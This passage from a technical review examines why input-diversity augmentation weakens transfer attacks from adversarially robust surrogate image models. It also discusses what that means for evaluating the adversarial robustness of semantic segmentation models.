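They attribute the difference to how noisy the surrogate's gradient is. To measure this noise, they compared the gradient at an image with the gradients at five random neighbours, each within one grey level of the image at every pixel. The average cosine similarity was about 0.64 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the robust one. Averaging over resized copies removes noise but also shifts the gradient's direction, because interpolation suppresses fine detail. When the gradient is noisy, removing the noise helps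 more than the shift hurts, but a stable gradient has little noise to remove.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose the gradient is a signal that the target shares plus random noise, and let $\rho$ be the ratio of signal energy to noise energy. The alignment between the gradient and the signal is then

$$A_{\text{without DI}} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{with DI}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + k/\rho}}.$$

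Here $c$ is the cosine between the signal and its resized version, and $k$ is how much of the noise survives resizing and averaging, relative to how much of the signal survives. With the illustrative values $c = 0.9$ and $k = 0.1$, DI raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.86 at $\rho = 1$, the value Jiang and Chen measured for the standard ResNet-50. At $\rho = 37$, the value for the 4/255 model, DI lowers it from 0.99 to 0.90.

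Direct measurements support part of this account. Averaging 20 transformed gradients reduced the variance of the attack direction for all six standard networks but increased it for eight of the nine robust ones. The shift in direction was similar in both groups. Bicubic interpolation, which preserves more fine detail than the usual bilinear interpolation, roughly halved the harm.

But the model doesn't predict individual cases well. A threshold calculated from an extended version of it gave the right sign for only two of seven new surrogates. The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 also doesn't fit, because its gradient is as noisy as a standard network's, so DI should help, but DI weakened its attacks by 6.6 points. Jiang and Chen therefore present the account as a candidate explanation. We suggest perturbation size as another possible explanation. Random resizing could make successive steps from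 a stable gradient cancel more often, leaving a smaller perturbation. Extending every perturbation to the full budget would test this.

Whatever the cause, the result contradicts the claim that more diversity always helps. If DI worked only by attacking many related models, it should help robust surrogates too, since they have just as many resized versions. That explanation could still hold if resizing raised a robust model's loss on clean images much more than a standard model's, which would violate the premise that resizing preserves loss. Noise reduction explains why DI helps standard surrogates but not robust ones without this extra assumption.

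In a test of transfer from the 4/255 surrogate to Swin-B, TI cut the success rate from 67.6% to 49.2%, while DI at $p=0.5$ cut it only to 60.7%. This is weaker evidence of a reversal, because the test had no standard surrogate for comparison, and TI also lowered transfer from a standard ResNet-50 to transformers in the 2026 benchmark. The paper also gives the ImageNet kernel width as 5 in one place and 15 in another.

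### Would the same happen in segmentation?

All the models in *The Scissors Effect* are classifiers. The segmentation experiments by Gu, He, Park and Song and their colleagues used perturbations computed on undefended surrogates, so they can't show whether the reversal also occurs in segmentation.

One reason to expect it is that the effect was several times larger on ImageNet than on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, and segmentation images are larger still. Another is that joint rescaling changes the image size far more than DI does. But resizing may also imitate real differences in how segmentation models combine scales, and that benefit could outweigh the harm. Suitable surrogates should be easy to obtain, because *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) builds robust segmentation models from adversarially trained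 ImageNet backbones in as little as a sixth of the training time.

The gradient measurement could also help explain why DI performed poorly in Park's experiments when SegFormer and Mask2Former were the source models. Their transformer design alone probably isn't the reason, since DI raised transfer from undefended Swin-B and ViT-B/16 classifiers by 23.3 and 13.2 points. If the segmentation models' gradients are unusually stable, perhaps because their loss averages over so many pixels, the noise explanation would apply to them even without adversarial training. If not, misaligned labels or black padding would be more likely explanations.

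### Consequences for robustness evaluation

A defended model can withstand transfer attacks and still fail under a white-box attack. In the *SegPGD* experiments, Gu and colleagues attacked defended models with 100 steps of white-box PGD. The mIoU of a PSPNet trained on three-step PGD fell to nearly zero. On VOC, a DeepLabv3 trained with DDC-AT, an earlier defence for segmentation, kept an mIoU of 10.98%, and one trained with SegPGD kept 18.24%. The defended DeepLabv3 in the 2021 transfer tests had kept 58% to 61%. The DeepLabv3 results may come from different models, but an evaluator who saw only the transfer scores could easily overestimate a model's robustness.

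A white-box test can also mislead if the attack is weak. Croce and colleagues found that existing attacks severely overestimated the robustness of segmentation models, and combined several new attacks with different objectives into one test. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports that no single attack was best for every model and scenario. Under its set of attacks, models trained on half clean and half perturbed images, including those from DDC-AT and SegPGD training, had no robustness by any measure. The models from Croce and colleagues had the highest pixel accuracy under attack but were still vulnerable as measured by mIoU computed per image and then averaged. This suggests they protect large objects at the expense of small ones, which a single accuracy score can hide.

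Transfer tests still help check for gradient masking, but an evaluator shouldn't leave DI on by default. Jiang and Chen warn that using it with a robust surrogate makes the model under test look more robust than it is. They have less evidence for this when the target is defended, because their four ImageNet targets had standard training. On CIFAR-10, DI lowered one robust surrogate's attack success by 6.8 points against an undefended VGG-16 but barely changed it against an adversarially trained target. On CIFAR-100, where every target was adversarially trained, DI changed success by between −0.1 and +1.5 points. Jiang and Chen acknowledge that the targets' robustness may explain why DI had little effect on them.

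The safest approach is to run each attack with and without augmentation and report the more damaging result. An evaluator may use the target's scores to choose between them, since the aim is to find the worst case. Jiang and Chen suggest switching DI off when the gradient similarity exceeds 0.92. This rule correctly predicted the sign of DI's effect for all seven new ImageNet surrogates, although one of the effects was too small to distinguish from zero. Over 27 combinations of model and dataset, however, it was right 21 times, no more often than checking whether the surrogate was adversarially trained.

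The choice of surrogates matters at least as much. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible and propose using at least three, including one similar to the target and one dissimilar. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' internal responses to the same inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest a CKA of about 0.55 or more for the similar surrogate and 0.35 or less for the dissimilar one, and propose then estimating the overall risk by regression.

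The proposal includes no experiments, and its thresholds are based on convolutional networks, so evaluators of segmentation models would need to recalibrate them. It also doesn't explicitly vary how the surrogates were trained. In Jiang and Chen's experiments, a ResNet-50's success against Swin-B ranged from 41% to 88% depending only on how the ResNet-50 was trained, so the surrogates used for testing should include at least one with light adversarial training.
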